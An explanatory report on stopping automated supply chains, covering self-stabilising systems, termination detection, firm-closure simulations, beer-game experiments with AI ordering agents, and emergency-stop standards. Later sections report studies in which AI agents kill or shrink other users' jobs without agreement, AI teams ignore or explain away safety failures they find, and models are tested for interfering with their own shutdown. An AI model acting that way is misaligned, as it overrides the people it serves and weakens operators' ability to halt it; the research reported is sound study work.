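Computer scientists define a strict form of self-repair called *self-stabilisation*, in which a system returns to correct behaviour without outside help from any starting condition, however badly a fault has scrambled its memory. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in 1974. His first example was a ring of machines that pass a token from one to the next, where only the holder may use a shared resource. If a fault leaves the ring with five tokens, his rules eventually reduce them to one.

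Such a system can never finish its work and stop for good, unless every part has a single output that is always correct. The lecture notes *Self-Stabilization and Recovery* prove this in a few lines.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the controller for a warehouse door, which should be open in some situations and closed in others, runs a program that is self-stabilising but can also finish. Suppose the program finishes in a situation where the door should be open, leaving certain contents in the controller's memory. Now suppose that, in a situation where the door should be closed, a fault fills the memory with exactly those contents. A self-stabilising program must recover from any starting condition, including this one. But with these memory contents the program has already finished, so it does nothing and the door stays open for ever, which contradicts the assumption that the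 program is self-stabilising.

The controller cannot tell from its own memory whether it finished correctly or a fault made it look finished, so its only protection is to keep checking. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2026) points out that a fault can likewise set a stored "all is well" marker when everything is broken.

Gouda and Multari proved a related result in 1991 for systems whose parts act only when they receive a message. Dolev, Israeli and Moran explain the argument in *Resource Bounds for Self-Stabilizing Message Driven Protocols*. Any such system has a possible state in which every part is waiting for a message and none is on its way. If a fault puts the system in that state, it cannot recover, because no part will ever act again. A self-stabilising system therefore needs something besides messages to set it going, and Gouda and Multari proposed timers that act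 when nothing has arrived for too long. An ordering network built this way could have no orders outstanding and no messages being sent, and still start up again when a timer ran out.

A system that never finishes can still become quiet. Aspnes describes self-stabilising systems that eventually keep checking but change nothing. Whether a system can do this depends on whether its parts can read back the messages they post for their neighbours. According to Cohen, Manoussakis and Pilard (2026), in *From State to Link-Register Model*, a part that can do so needs to rewrite a message only when it is wrong, but a part that cannot must keep rewriting it for ever, because corruption would otherwise go unnoticed. In some idealised models, checking does not count as a step, so a quiet system's run can formally end, although a real machine would still use power to check.

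### Making "off" the target

The theorem does not apply when operators delete the program's code or cut its power. It concerns what a program does under its own rules, and the lecture notes assume that faults damage only the program's memory, not its code or hardware.

A gentler method is to change the system's instructions. The notes allow a self-stabilising system to take instructions from a protected store that it cannot alter, and the system then works towards whatever result is correct for those instructions. If the instructions are to run three copies of the ordering agent, the system replaces any copy that fails. If someone changes the number to zero, the same repair process shuts down all three copies and any that somebody later starts by mistake.

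Whether a halt lasts therefore depends on who can change the targets and how many there are. In the peanut case, the manager could have set the ordering agent's target to zero, and the monitoring program would have left the agent off. Someone would also have had to change the older reordering rule's separate target. A chain with eight organisations may have dozens of such targets, some written years ago by people who have since left. The targets also need good protection, because the repair process would enforce a change made by an impostor.

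### Idle parts and messages on the way

After ordering a stop, operators need to know whether the work has ended, and checking each part in turn is not enough. Suppose the manager rings the kitchen at 6:00 and learns that its ovens are off and nothing is scheduled. At 6:02, the warehouse's software sends the kitchen an order for more peanut meal, then goes idle. At 6:05, the warehouse reports that it is idle. Both reports were true when they were made, but at 6:10 the kitchen starts cooking to fill the order.

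Computer scientists call this problem *termination detection*. Mittal, Venkatesan and Peri set out the usual definitions in *Message-Optimal and Latency-Optimal Termination Detection Algorithms for Arbitrary Topologies*. Each part is either active or passive. Only an active part can send messages, and it may become passive at any time. A passive part becomes active again when a message arrives. The work has terminated only when every part is passive and no messages are in transit. Both conditions must hold at the same moment, which is hard to establish when nobody can see the whole system at once.

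Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solved the problem for work that begins with a single message from outside. Every message eventually earns a reply, and the timing of the replies carries the information:

- When a message makes a part active, the part remembers who sent it and holds back the reply.
- It answers any other messages that arrive while it is busy without waiting for its own work to end.
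- It answers the first message only after it has finished working and has received replies to everything it sent.

Suppose a first message leads a wholesaler to order meals from a kitchen, which then orders vegetables from a packer. The packer replies when it has finished, then the kitchen, then the wholesaler. The parts still involved form a tree that leads back to the first message, and a part can leave only when no other part branches from it. The tree is empty when the wholesaler replies to the first message. Dijkstra and Scholten proved that this reply always comes once the work has ended and never earlier.

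Mittal and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, any method of detecting that a system's work has ended needs at least as many extra messages as the work itself uses. In a supply chain, every order, delivery and payment might therefore need a matching confirmation, and every company would have to take part.

When work can begin in many places, as it does in a supply chain, Safra's algorithm is more suitable. A token travels round all the parts and adds up the messages each has sent minus the messages it has received. A part passes the token on only when it is idle. A total of zero suggests that no messages are in transit, but a message can overtake the token, so that its arrival is counted but its departure is not. The algorithm therefore marks the parts where this may have happened and sends the token round again.

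*A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) extends the method to networks in which parts may crash. Messages from a crashed part can arrive long after the crash. The extended algorithm requires every part to ignore messages from any sender it has recorded as crashed, so those messages can no longer start new work. A supply chain could use a similar rule, in which the kitchen refuses orders from any ordering agent it has recorded as switched off by operators. Such methods are easy to get wrong, and Fokkink and colleagues found a subtle error in an earlier version of the algorithm when they checked it by computer.

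Self-repair makes detection harder still. All these methods depend on passive parts becoming active only when they receive a message, but the timers that Gouda and Multari called for can activate them without one. A supply chain could therefore pass the test and later start again. Durand and Kutten (2020), in *Reducing the Number of Messages in Self-stabilizing Protocols*, built a detector that recovers from faults, but after a fault it can report that work has ended when it has not. That is acceptable for their purpose, because the false report only causes the system to check itself and start the work again. Operators trying to keep the work stopped would be wrongly told that it had ended, and the system would then restart it.

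### Networks with all three properties

A good halt is complete, selective and lasting, and redundancy, dependency and self-repair each make one of these requirements harder to meet. If operators miss one redundant substitute, it can carry on the function. Dependency can spread a stop to parts that operators meant to spare. A self-repairing system treats the halt as damage and tries to undo it.

Redundancy and self-repair together make a function harder to halt than either does alone. Suppose twenty copies of a program can each perform the function, and operators stop each copy after it has run for five minutes, but a monitor restarts it thirty seconds later. Each copy then has a one in eleven chance of being off at any moment. If the copies are independent, the chance that all twenty are off together is less than one in 10²⁰, so operators could keep stopping copies for years without ever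 halting the function.

Operators who see one supplier still running may respond by stopping more of the network, perhaps the payment system or the electricity supply. That brings the network closer to a cascading failure, and the operators are unlikely to know how close it is.

The order of the steps therefore matters. If operators stop the machines first, any monitoring program may restart them. It is better to change the targets first, so that automatic repair maintains the halt, and then tell every recipient to refuse new orders for the product. It makes sense to stop the machines only after both steps, then wait for the messages and lorries already on their way and check that nothing has started again. In the chilled-food chain, changing the targets alone requires finding every rule that can order a peanut meal.

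## Simulations of closing firms in real supply networks

Buldyrev and colleagues connected the power stations and computers in their model at random, but real firms choose their suppliers. Tax offices and credit agencies record many of those choices, so researchers can use the records to model a country's supply network, close some of the firms in the model and calculate what happens to the rest.

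### How a stop spreads in the models

The models contain firms, the trade links between them, and a rule for how much each firm can make from the inputs it has. The usual rule treats some inputs as essential. For example, a kitchen with all its trays but only half its vegetables can make only half its meals, but it can go on cooking for some time without its consultants. Some models also give each firm a stock of its inputs.

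Suppose the vegetable packer in the chilled-food chain closes. The kitchen uses up its stored vegetables and asks any other packers it deals with for more. If they can't supply enough, it cuts production and the hospital gets fewer meals. The packer also stops buying from its farms, which lose those sales at once, without the delay that stocks and other suppliers give the kitchen. The simulation repeats these steps for the customers' customers and the suppliers' suppliers.

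### A month without Tokyo

Inoue and Todo (2020), in *The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains*, simulated a lockdown of central Tokyo in a network of 966,627 Japanese firms and about 3.5 million links between them. Firms aimed to hold nine days' stock on average, a figure fitted to the aftermath of the 2011 earthquake. The lockdown closed everything except essential sectors such as shops, utilities, transport and health care, which halted 21% of national production. Customers could order more from existing suppliers but could not find new ones.

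| Length of lockdown | Loss in Tokyo (trillion yen) | Loss elsewhere in Japan (trillion yen) | Total, as share of annual GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.309 | 0.252 | 0.1% |
| 1 week | 2.17 | 1.54 | 0.7% |
| 2 weeks | 4.33 | 4.92 | 1.7% |
| 1 month | 9.28 | 18.4 | 5.2% |
| 2 months | 18.6 | 49.5 | 12.8% |

Even a one-day stop in Tokyo caused losses in the rest of the country equal to 82% of Tokyo's own. After a month, Japan's daily output was down 86%. Losses outside Tokyo more than tripled between the end of the first week and the end of the second, roughly when nine days' stock would run out. A stop can also spread through the network by many routes. On average, fewer than five links separate any two firms, and almost half the firms belong to a single group in which each one supplies every other, directly or through intermediaries.

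Inoue and Todo simulated several changes to the lockdown, and none made much difference to the national loss once the lockdown had lasted a month. Closing the essential sectors as well raised Tokyo's own loss by 52% but the national loss by only 13%, so exempting them had saved relatively little. Letting firms with headquarters in Tokyo keep their branches and factories elsewhere open cut the direct loss by about two-thirds but the national loss by less than a fifth. Giving factories priority over households for scarce goods made almost no difference.

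Japan did restrict business in April and May 2020, although by request and much less severely. Inoue, Murase and Todo (2021), in *Do economic effects of the anti-COVID-19 lockdowns in different regions interact*, ran a version of the model on those restrictions and got a loss of 35.0 trillion yen. A monthly index of business activity implied a loss of 7.52 trillion, about a fifth as much. The two estimates agreed only after the researchers scaled down the assumed cuts in firms' capacity to 26.7% of their original size. They suspect that these cuts, taken from earlier research, were too large for Japan. But the model would also overestimate the loss if it spread losses too strongly, and fitting one multiplier to one event cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Because the model overestimated the loss here, the 86% figure is best read as a worst case.

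The same simulation shows how a partial restart can stall. When 39 of Japan's 47 prefectures reopened on 14 May, simulated output jumped, but it fell again within days because the main industrial centres, around Tokyo and Osaka, were still restricted.

### Which single firms matter most

Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, asked what would happen if just one firm closed. Their "economic systemic risk index" estimates the share of a country's output that would be affected if a given firm stopped and nobody replaced its supply or its orders. They calculated it for 91,595 Hungarian firms, using value-added tax records from 2017:

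1. The chosen firm delivers nothing and orders nothing.
2. Its customers and suppliers reduce their output. The loss passed on to customers is smaller if the firm has a small share of its industry's sales, since they can probably buy the same thing elsewhere.
3. The calculation repeats along the network until output hardly changes, and then adds up the losses.

For 99.8% of firms, closing the firm affected less than 1% of national output. But closing any one of 32 firms, 0.035% of the total, could affect about 23% of output, and it was the same 23% each time. About two-thirds of these firms depend on one another so heavily that closing any one of them closes the others, and the remaining third supply that group. The largest of the 32 is thousands of times bigger than the smallest, so a list of the country's biggest companies would miss some of them.

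The result depends heavily on the production rule. If firms can keep producing in part when any one input is missing, the group of 32 disappears. If every input is essential, 66 firms can each affect about 42% of output. Diem and colleagues chose a rule between these extremes, in which manufacturers need physical goods but can manage for a time without services. They applied it by industry, so it may be wrong for a particular factory.

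### Which firms to close first

In *Firm-level supply chains to minimize unemployment and economic losses*, Stangl, Borsos and colleagues (2024) used the index to study something close to a deliberate halt. They asked which firms a government should close to cut Hungary's carbon emissions by 20% while losing as few jobs as possible.

They explain the problem with five imaginary firms, A to E, which together emit ten units of carbon dioxide. D is the largest emitter, with three units. It is also E's only supplier and one of C's. If the government closes D, E has to stop too and lays off its three workers, while C halves its output and its staff. Emissions fall by five units, three from D and one each from C and E, but 70% of all jobs are lost. The government could instead close A and B, which supply only C. C again halves its output, but D and E carry on. Emissions fall by the same five units,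 and only 30% of jobs are lost.

Stangl and colleagues then turned to the real network of 243,399 firms. They considered closing 119 industrial firms that are covered by the EU's emissions trading system and together produce a third of Hungary's emissions, and compared different orders of closure.

| Order of closure | Firms closed | Emissions cut | Jobs lost | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
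| Largest emitters first | 7 | 20% | 29% | 33% |
| Fewest employees first | 102 | 17% | 28% | 32% |
| Least damage to jobs across the network first | 107 | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| Most emissions saved per job lost across the network first | 23 | 20% | 2% | 2% |

Closing the firms with the fewest employees first does almost as much harm as closing the largest emitters first, because it eventually reaches a firm that much of the economy needs. Closing a single mining company in the data would lead to the loss of about 28% of jobs. Nearly all the damage in these two orders, the worst of those simulated, could therefore come from closing one firm.

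The best closing order consists mostly of power companies. The country's largest emitter, for example, produces 7% of national emissions, but closing it would eliminate only about 1% of jobs. The real losses may be higher, for two reasons. The tax records cover sales between firms, so they leave out the electricity that power companies sell to households. The model also assumes that other power companies can easily replace those that close, yet it leaves out the emissions the replacements would produce. If they burned coal or gas, those emissions would offset some of the reduction.

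Choosing the order helps only if the government stops before the end of the list, because closing all 119 firms eliminates 32% of jobs and 38% of output in any order. The best order in the table may not be the best possible, since Stangl and colleagues tested eleven rules of thumb and there are more than 10³⁵ possible combinations of the 119 firms.

### Closing several firms at once

For most pairs of firms, the damage from closing both is about the sum of the damage from closing each alone, but the exceptions matter for anyone planning a halt.

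Closing a supplier and its customer at the same time can cost less than closing them separately, because the trade between them is lost only once. Inoue, Murase and Todo (2021) found in *Lockdowns need geographic coordination because of propagation of economic effects* that, for every pair of Japanese prefectures, restricting both at the same time cost less than restricting them at different times.

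Closing two firms that can substitute for each other can reduce a supply network's output by far more than the two separate closures combined. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) gives an example from Ecuador's seafood supply network. Closing the largest cargo-handling firm reduces the network's output by 6.5%, and closing the fifth-largest reduces it by 0.2%, but closing both reduces it by 35%. Closing the two largest reduces it by only 6.7%, so dangerous pairs cannot be identified by market share.

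This happens because the index scales down the effect of a supplier's closure according to the supplier's share of what its industry still produces. While its rivals are working, a supplier with 5% of sales passes on about a twentieth of the loss. If the industry has shrunk to a tenth of its normal size, the same supplier passes on half. In the most extreme pair that Fialkowski and colleagues found, a small firm supplied one of the companies on which the whole economy depended, and a large firm in the same industry was the obvious alternative. The losses from closing each firm alone added up to 0.36% of national output. Closing both reduced output by 94%, about 257 times as much.

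Only 0.14% of two million randomly chosen pairs of firms did more than four times the expected damage when closed together, and most of those had a tiny effect on the economy. A deliberate halt is not random, however, because operators have to close every firm that can perform a function to stop it completely. Closing substitutes together makes the losses multiply.

### What the models leave out

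Most of the simplifications make a stop look worse than it would be. Firms get no warning, so they cannot build up stock beforehand. Prices do not rise, although higher prices might direct scarce goods to the firms that others need most. The Hungarian and Ecuadorian data omit imports, which could replace some lost supplies. The index also leaves out stocks and does not model time. Fialkowski and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on damage that might take months to develop.

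Some simplifications work in the opposite direction. The models treat firms in the same industry as making the same product, although a salad packer cannot replace a frozen pea packer. The Tokyo simulation places each firm at its headquarters. This probably exaggerates the loss in Tokyo and understates the spread to other regions, as Inoue and Todo (2020) point out in *The propagation of the economic impact through supply chains*, an earlier version of their paper.

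The most important assumption is that firms cannot change suppliers. Inoue and Todo accept that this exaggerates the damage, but argue that few firms could find new suppliers within two months. A later analysis of tax data partly supports them. Reisch, Borsos and Thurner (2025), in *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level*, followed Hungarian firms from 2014 to 2022 and found that 55% of supply links present in one year had gone by the next. The biggest trading relationships were much steadier, with about 99% surviving from one month to the next. The assumption is therefore reasonable for a one-month lockdown, but much less so for the Hungarian closure study, which looks a year ahead.

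Models that assume customers cannot find new suppliers make a deliberate halt look more lasting as well as more harmful, because in them a closed function stays closed. In reality customers would search for replacements. In a small theoretical model in *The Formation of Production Networks* (Vu, Carrella and colleagues, 2025), firms can reshape the supply network after a supplier closes, even though they learn only from their own profits and know nothing about the rest of it. Automated purchasing software could probably find and approve a new supplier much faster than a human buyer, but it could not build a factory any faster, so the gain would depend on how much spare capacity already existed.

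Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, model world trade with rerouting. When a strait or canal closes, ships take a longer route if there is one, buyers turn to suppliers they can still reach, and sellers look for other customers. These adjustments reduce the damage but cannot replace all the lost trade, at least over the short period the model covers. A sustained closure of the Strait of Hormuz costs about 2.8% of world GDP in the model, or as little as half that if pipelines carry some of the oil around it. South Korea loses about 10% of its GDP because its refineries and power plants run mainly on oil and gas from the Gulf. The model works with whole industries in each country, though, so it would not capture the role of a single critical firm.

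Rewiring a supply network in advance could also make a halt safer. In *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring*, Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner (2025) simulated repeated swaps between suppliers of the same kind of product in six networks from Ecuador and Hungary, keeping each firm's inputs and output close to their original levels. Favouring swaps that lowered the average risk index reduced that average by 16% to 50%, while random swaps left it about the same. The networks settled at these lower levels only after several tens of thousands of swaps. About 10,000 swaps change each link once, and Hungarian firms already make that many changes in under two years, but someone would have to persuade them to choose the swaps that reduce risk.

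The network might also keep changing after a halt. *The Radical Complexity of Rewiring Supplier-Buyer Networks* models firms that switch suppliers whenever this raises their profits. One switch prompts others, and the larger the network, the longer the switching lasts. With millions of firms it may never end, so a map of the network drawn before the halt could soon be wrong.

### What a planner would need to know

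Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. Devetak and Klimek (2026), in *ESRIcascade.jl*, cut the time needed to test the closure of every firm in an artificial economy of 100,000 firms from 16 hours to 7 minutes. Their program can also test partial closures. The harder task is finding out enough about the real network. Before halting one function and sparing the rest, a planner would need to know:

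- every firm that performs the function, including those that could start doing so;
- which of their customers provide essential services, and which inputs those customers cannot do without;
- how many days' stock each of those customers holds;
- how much spare capacity the remaining suppliers have, and how quickly they could use it.

Tax records help with the first two items because they show who pays whom and how much. They do not show which product changed hands, how much is in storage or which machines are idle. They are also confidential, so Diem and colleagues worked with anonymous data and could not name the 32 firms they had found. The gaps are wider across borders. Pichler, Diem and colleagues estimate in *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (2023) that the world has more than 300 million firms and 13 billion supply links, and most countries have no map of their own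 share.

Software in an automated chain has to track stocks, orders and capacity, so it would record much of the missing information. That information would be spread across the companies that run the software. In the chilled-food chain, tax records might show that the wholesaler buys from the kitchen and sells to the hospital, but only the kitchen's system lists which meals contain peanut, and only the hospital knows that it has one day's food left.

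## Experiments with ordering chains and teams of AI agents

The simulated firms in Japan and Hungary followed fixed rules. In a real chain, someone at each company decides how much to order, usually without seeing the other companies' stocks. Those decisions affect how much is still moving when a halt begins. Researchers have studied such decisions for decades with a classroom exercise called the beer game, first with people and now with AI agents.

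### The beer game

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each simulated week, every player receives goods, fills as many orders as stock allows and decides how much to order from the next player up the chain. The player running the factory decides how much beer to brew instead. Orders and shipments both take time to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week and leaving a case on back order costs $1, and each team tries to keep its total cost down. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

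Sterman (1987) described the standard experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. He ran 48 games with 192 students and managers and analysed the 11 games (44 players) that had reliable records. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 onwards. Yet factory orders climbed to an average peak of 32 cases a week before collapsing as unwanted stock piled up. This growth of order swings from the customer to the factory is known as the bullwhip effect. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

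The main cause was that players took account of only about a third of the goods they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares them to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. One factory player ignored outstanding orders, brewed up to 50 cases a week and ended the game with far too much stock. Most players blamed the customers and guessed that demand had risen and then fallen. But Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the problem persists even when every player knows how demand is distributed.

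People who halt a chain could make the same mistake. If they count only the goods in warehouses, they will underestimate how much is still to come, and they may think someone has disobeyed the halt when it arrives.

### Goods that arrive after the last sale

In a steady chain, the quantity on order equals the weekly flow multiplied by the delay in weeks. In Sterman's example, a shop that wants 1,000 items a week from a supplier six weeks away needs 6,000 on order. The same calculation gives the quantity still to arrive when a chain stops.

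Suppose customers buy 100 cases a week and shipping takes two weeks between tiers. The four tiers have three links between them, so 600 cases are in transit when customers stop buying. If suppliers also take a week to receive and ship each order, each link has another 100 cases ordered but not yet shipped, or 300 in all. How many of these cases arrive depends on how each company learns of the halt.

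| How the companies stop | Cases the retailer still receives | Wholesaler | Distributor | Total deliveries | Last delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers stop shipping at once | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 | Week 2 |
| All companies stop ordering at once, but fill existing orders | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 | Week 3 |
| Each company carries on until its own customer stops ordering | 300 | 400 | 500 | 1,200 | Week 5 |

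The totals count a case twice if it moves down two tiers, and they exclude any batches the factory has started. In the bottom row, the retailer stops ordering immediately, but the wholesaler learns of it a week later, the distributor after two weeks and the factory after three. The totals would be higher if the chain already had a backlog. At the worst point in Sterman's games, the average backlog was 35 cases, more than four weeks of customer demand.

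Automation could cut the order delay to almost nothing, which would lower all three totals to 600. Lowering them further would require faster transport or a way to call goods back. Sterman's players could order nothing for a week, but they could not cancel an earlier order. He notes that real buyers sometimes can, and that cancellations may exceed new orders, as they did in the US nuclear power industry in the 1970s. Software can also have an equivalent of goods in transit. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that an AI agent's action can still take effect after the program that cancelled it has registered the cancellation.

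### AI agents in the same chain

AI agents now play the game at much lower cost than students do, but their results are inconsistent. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, each model played the same 25-week game 30 times. Customers bought the same amounts every time, yet the standard deviation of total cost ranged from 26% to 52% of the average, depending on the model. Orders differed more between runs at the factory than at the retailer, and the differences grew as the game went on. Taking a majority vote among 100 answers for each order did not help, but limiting what each agent could spend cut costs by 25% to 41% in three of the models.

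*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek and GPT agents shared the players' main weakness of giving too little weight to goods on order. Showing every agent the others' stocks and backlogs reduced the swings. Without that information, putting a more capable model in charge of one company further up the chain lowered that company's costs but raised the chain's total costs. An upgrade that saves one company money could therefore leave more unwanted stock in the chain when a halt begins.

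A pause in orders is poor evidence that an agent has stopped. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) tested three small models in a similar four-company chain. The agents tended to run down their stock and then reorder in bulk, and two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of decisions. One retailer agent ordered nothing for two periods, then 24 units in each of the next two. Some zeros were failures to answer, which the software at first recorded as decisions to order nothing. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of the supplier's orders was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. Rerunning the same game changed some of these figures as much as 17-fold.

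In the experiment closest to a halt, the reason for extra orders partly disappears. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) places a port between the factory and an importer. On day 11, all four companies received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update either raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. No company could cancel an order. For the cases where the update lowered the risk and the port stayed open, the table compares the agents with a formula that orders up to a target stock and raises that target in proportion to the risk.

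| Who placed the orders | Chain's orders on the day the risk fell, compared with no warning | Surplus stock over the next 12 days (units × days held) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | −1.9 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | −0.1 | 54 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +0.6 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +1.6 | 139 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +5.4 | 134 |

The formula cut its orders below normal to work off the extra stock. Three of the four AI chains were still ordering more than normal, although most of their surplus came from orders they had placed under the first warning. The remaining 30% risk justified some caution, but the formula allowed for that risk too, and in normal weather it ran the chain more cheaply than any of the models. For routine reordering, a formula may therefore lower companies' costs and also be easier to halt, because operators can set its target to zero.

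No experiment of this kind appears to have permanently ended customer demand or told the ordering agents to stop. A researcher could easily cut demand to zero in week 20, tell one, some or all of the agents to stop, and count the cases they order and receive afterwards. Researchers have more often tested whether single models interfere with their own shutdown. Those tests leave out the orders that other companies are already filling.

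### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Someone also has to notice that a halt is necessary. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

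Teams favoured safety much less than single agents did. With the three models that showed the largest differences, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59, 36 and 35 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. With two older or smaller models, the difference was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the model with the 59-point gap had the smallest gap of all, at 3 points. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of its members, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

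Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer of its failures. When they discovered one, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. On average across the models, single agents' programs caught a share of the cases 24 percentage points higher than teams' programs did. Among runs that matched on testing, discovery and attempts at repair, the difference was only 4 points. This evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with the remedies that worked.

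The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system. Together, these raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety, asking them to review each other's work, and requiring them to report concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap.

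In the peanut case, one agent at the kitchen might manage recipes and another might print labels. Each could do its own job correctly without either comparing the recipes with the labels. The experiment suggests that letting every agent call a halt would be less effective than making one agent or person responsible for checking the finished meal and able to stop it. That is feasible inside the kitchen but harder across the chain, because the lead in the experiment could edit every file in a shared workspace, whereas no one at the wholesaler can edit the kitchen's schedule. The experiment also used only models from one developer, Anthropic, and none of the teams had to stop anything already running.

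### Agents that serve different users

Agents at different companies also have different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios in which each agent served its own user but all shared a resource. In one set, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Their agents could message one another and start, shrink or kill jobs. Groups of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent that acted for everyone.

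Larger groups left more of the work undone. As the number of agents rose from four to sixteen, the share that took any action fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also interfered with other users' jobs about four to seven times per run, killing or shrinking them without agreement, while Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually did better in runs with such interference, so a test that measured only the group's result would reward it. In a supply chain, a necessary halt might therefore fail because every agent waits for another to act, or an agent might stop another company's work without authority.

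Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the results at every group size. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise without a common designer may have no lead, and a lead barely helped in another set of scenarios. In those scenarios, agents arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medicine. Before the final order was placed, the request had been sent to the agent placing it in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but had reached the text the model was working from in only 47% to 67%.

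A stop message could arrive too late in the same way. A rule in the ordering software helped by blocking the final order while the agent had unread messages. When the researchers reran failed attempts with this rule, 73% of Opus 5 runs and 62% of Sonnet 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% and 30% when they reran the attempts without it. A kitchen could apply a similar rule before each batch of meals, so that its ovens would not start while a message from the wholesaler was unread. The kitchen would have to install the rule itself and decide in advance which messages from the wholesaler count as an order to stop.

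## Industrial plants: stopping procedures and accident inquiries

Like most industrial machines, the kitchen's ovens would also have an emergency-stop button, which does not depend on reading anyone's messages. Engineers have spent decades working out what should happen when someone presses one. They have also had to deal with plants that become dangerous when they lose power, and with connected plants under different managers. Most of this experience comes from equipment that people supervise from a control room, so it applies more directly to the machines in an automated chain than to its ordering software.

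### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains them for factory engineers.

| Category | What the controls do | Power to the motors afterwards | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Off | A light conveyor that stops almost immediately anyway |
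| 1 | Bring the machine to rest under power | Off once it has stopped | A heavy spinning drum that its motor can brake |
| 2 | Bring the machine to rest under power | On | A robot arm that holds a part in position between tasks |

Some machines stop faster or more safely with the power on. A heavy drum may spin for minutes after the power is cut, but its motor could brake it in seconds. An electromagnet carrying a steel plate drops it when the current fails, so an emergency stop should halt the crane and leave the magnet on.

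A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops. A person must be able to start one with a single action, as an early edition specified (ISO, 1996), and it must override every other command. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power might move again. The button stays locked in until someone releases it by hand, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. A halted machine therefore stays halted by default, whereas cloud software usually restarts automatically.

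Engineers regard the emergency stop button as a backup and rely first on safe design and guards that keep people away from moving parts. A button helps only if someone notices the danger in time and is close enough to press it.

### How much one button stops

When machines are linked, designers must also decide how many of them each button stops, which engineers call the button's *span of control*. Suppose the kitchen has an oven, a conveyor, a tray sealer and a labelling machine. If the sealer's button stops only the sealer, the conveyor keeps pushing trays into it. If the button also stops the oven, a batch of half-cooked food stays warm and someone has to throw it away. Stopping the sealer and the conveyor but letting the oven finish its batch is probably best, provided there is somewhere to put the hot trays.

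Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop button normally stops the whole machine. Designers may limit it to part of the machine if stopping everything would create a new hazard or disrupt production needlessly, but they must then clearly mark what it stops. ISO 11161 covers systems of two or more interconnected machines and deals only with the safety of their connections (ISO, 2007). iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 11161:2007*, a summary of the same edition, lists documents that the people who assemble such a system should prepare, including ones describing its boundaries, the flow of materials through it and the roles of the integrator, the user and the suppliers.

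The integrator, the company that puts the machines together, has to work out the span of each stop control. The chilled-food chain has no integrator, so when the wholesaler's manager shut down the ordering agent, no one had listed what else would stop.

### Stops that bypass the normal controls

Many hazardous plants have a *safety instrumented system*, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that automatically shuts a process down when a measurement passes a fixed limit. The ordinary controls of a chemical reactor might keep its pressure near 6 bar. If the pressure reaches 10 bar, the safety system closes the feed valve, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. Engineers keep the two systems separate because a fault in the ordinary controls may cause the danger. They also usually fit the valve with a spring that closes it when the signal is lost, so a cut cable stops the plant.

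A faulty sensor could stop the plant for no reason or fail to stop it when necessary. Many systems therefore use three sensors and stop the plant when at least two signal danger. Suppose each sensor independently has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of a false alarm when there is none. These chances are far higher than a real plant would accept, but they make the effect easy to see.

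| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Three sensors, any one can stop the plant | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three sensors, all must agree | 3% | 0.0001% |

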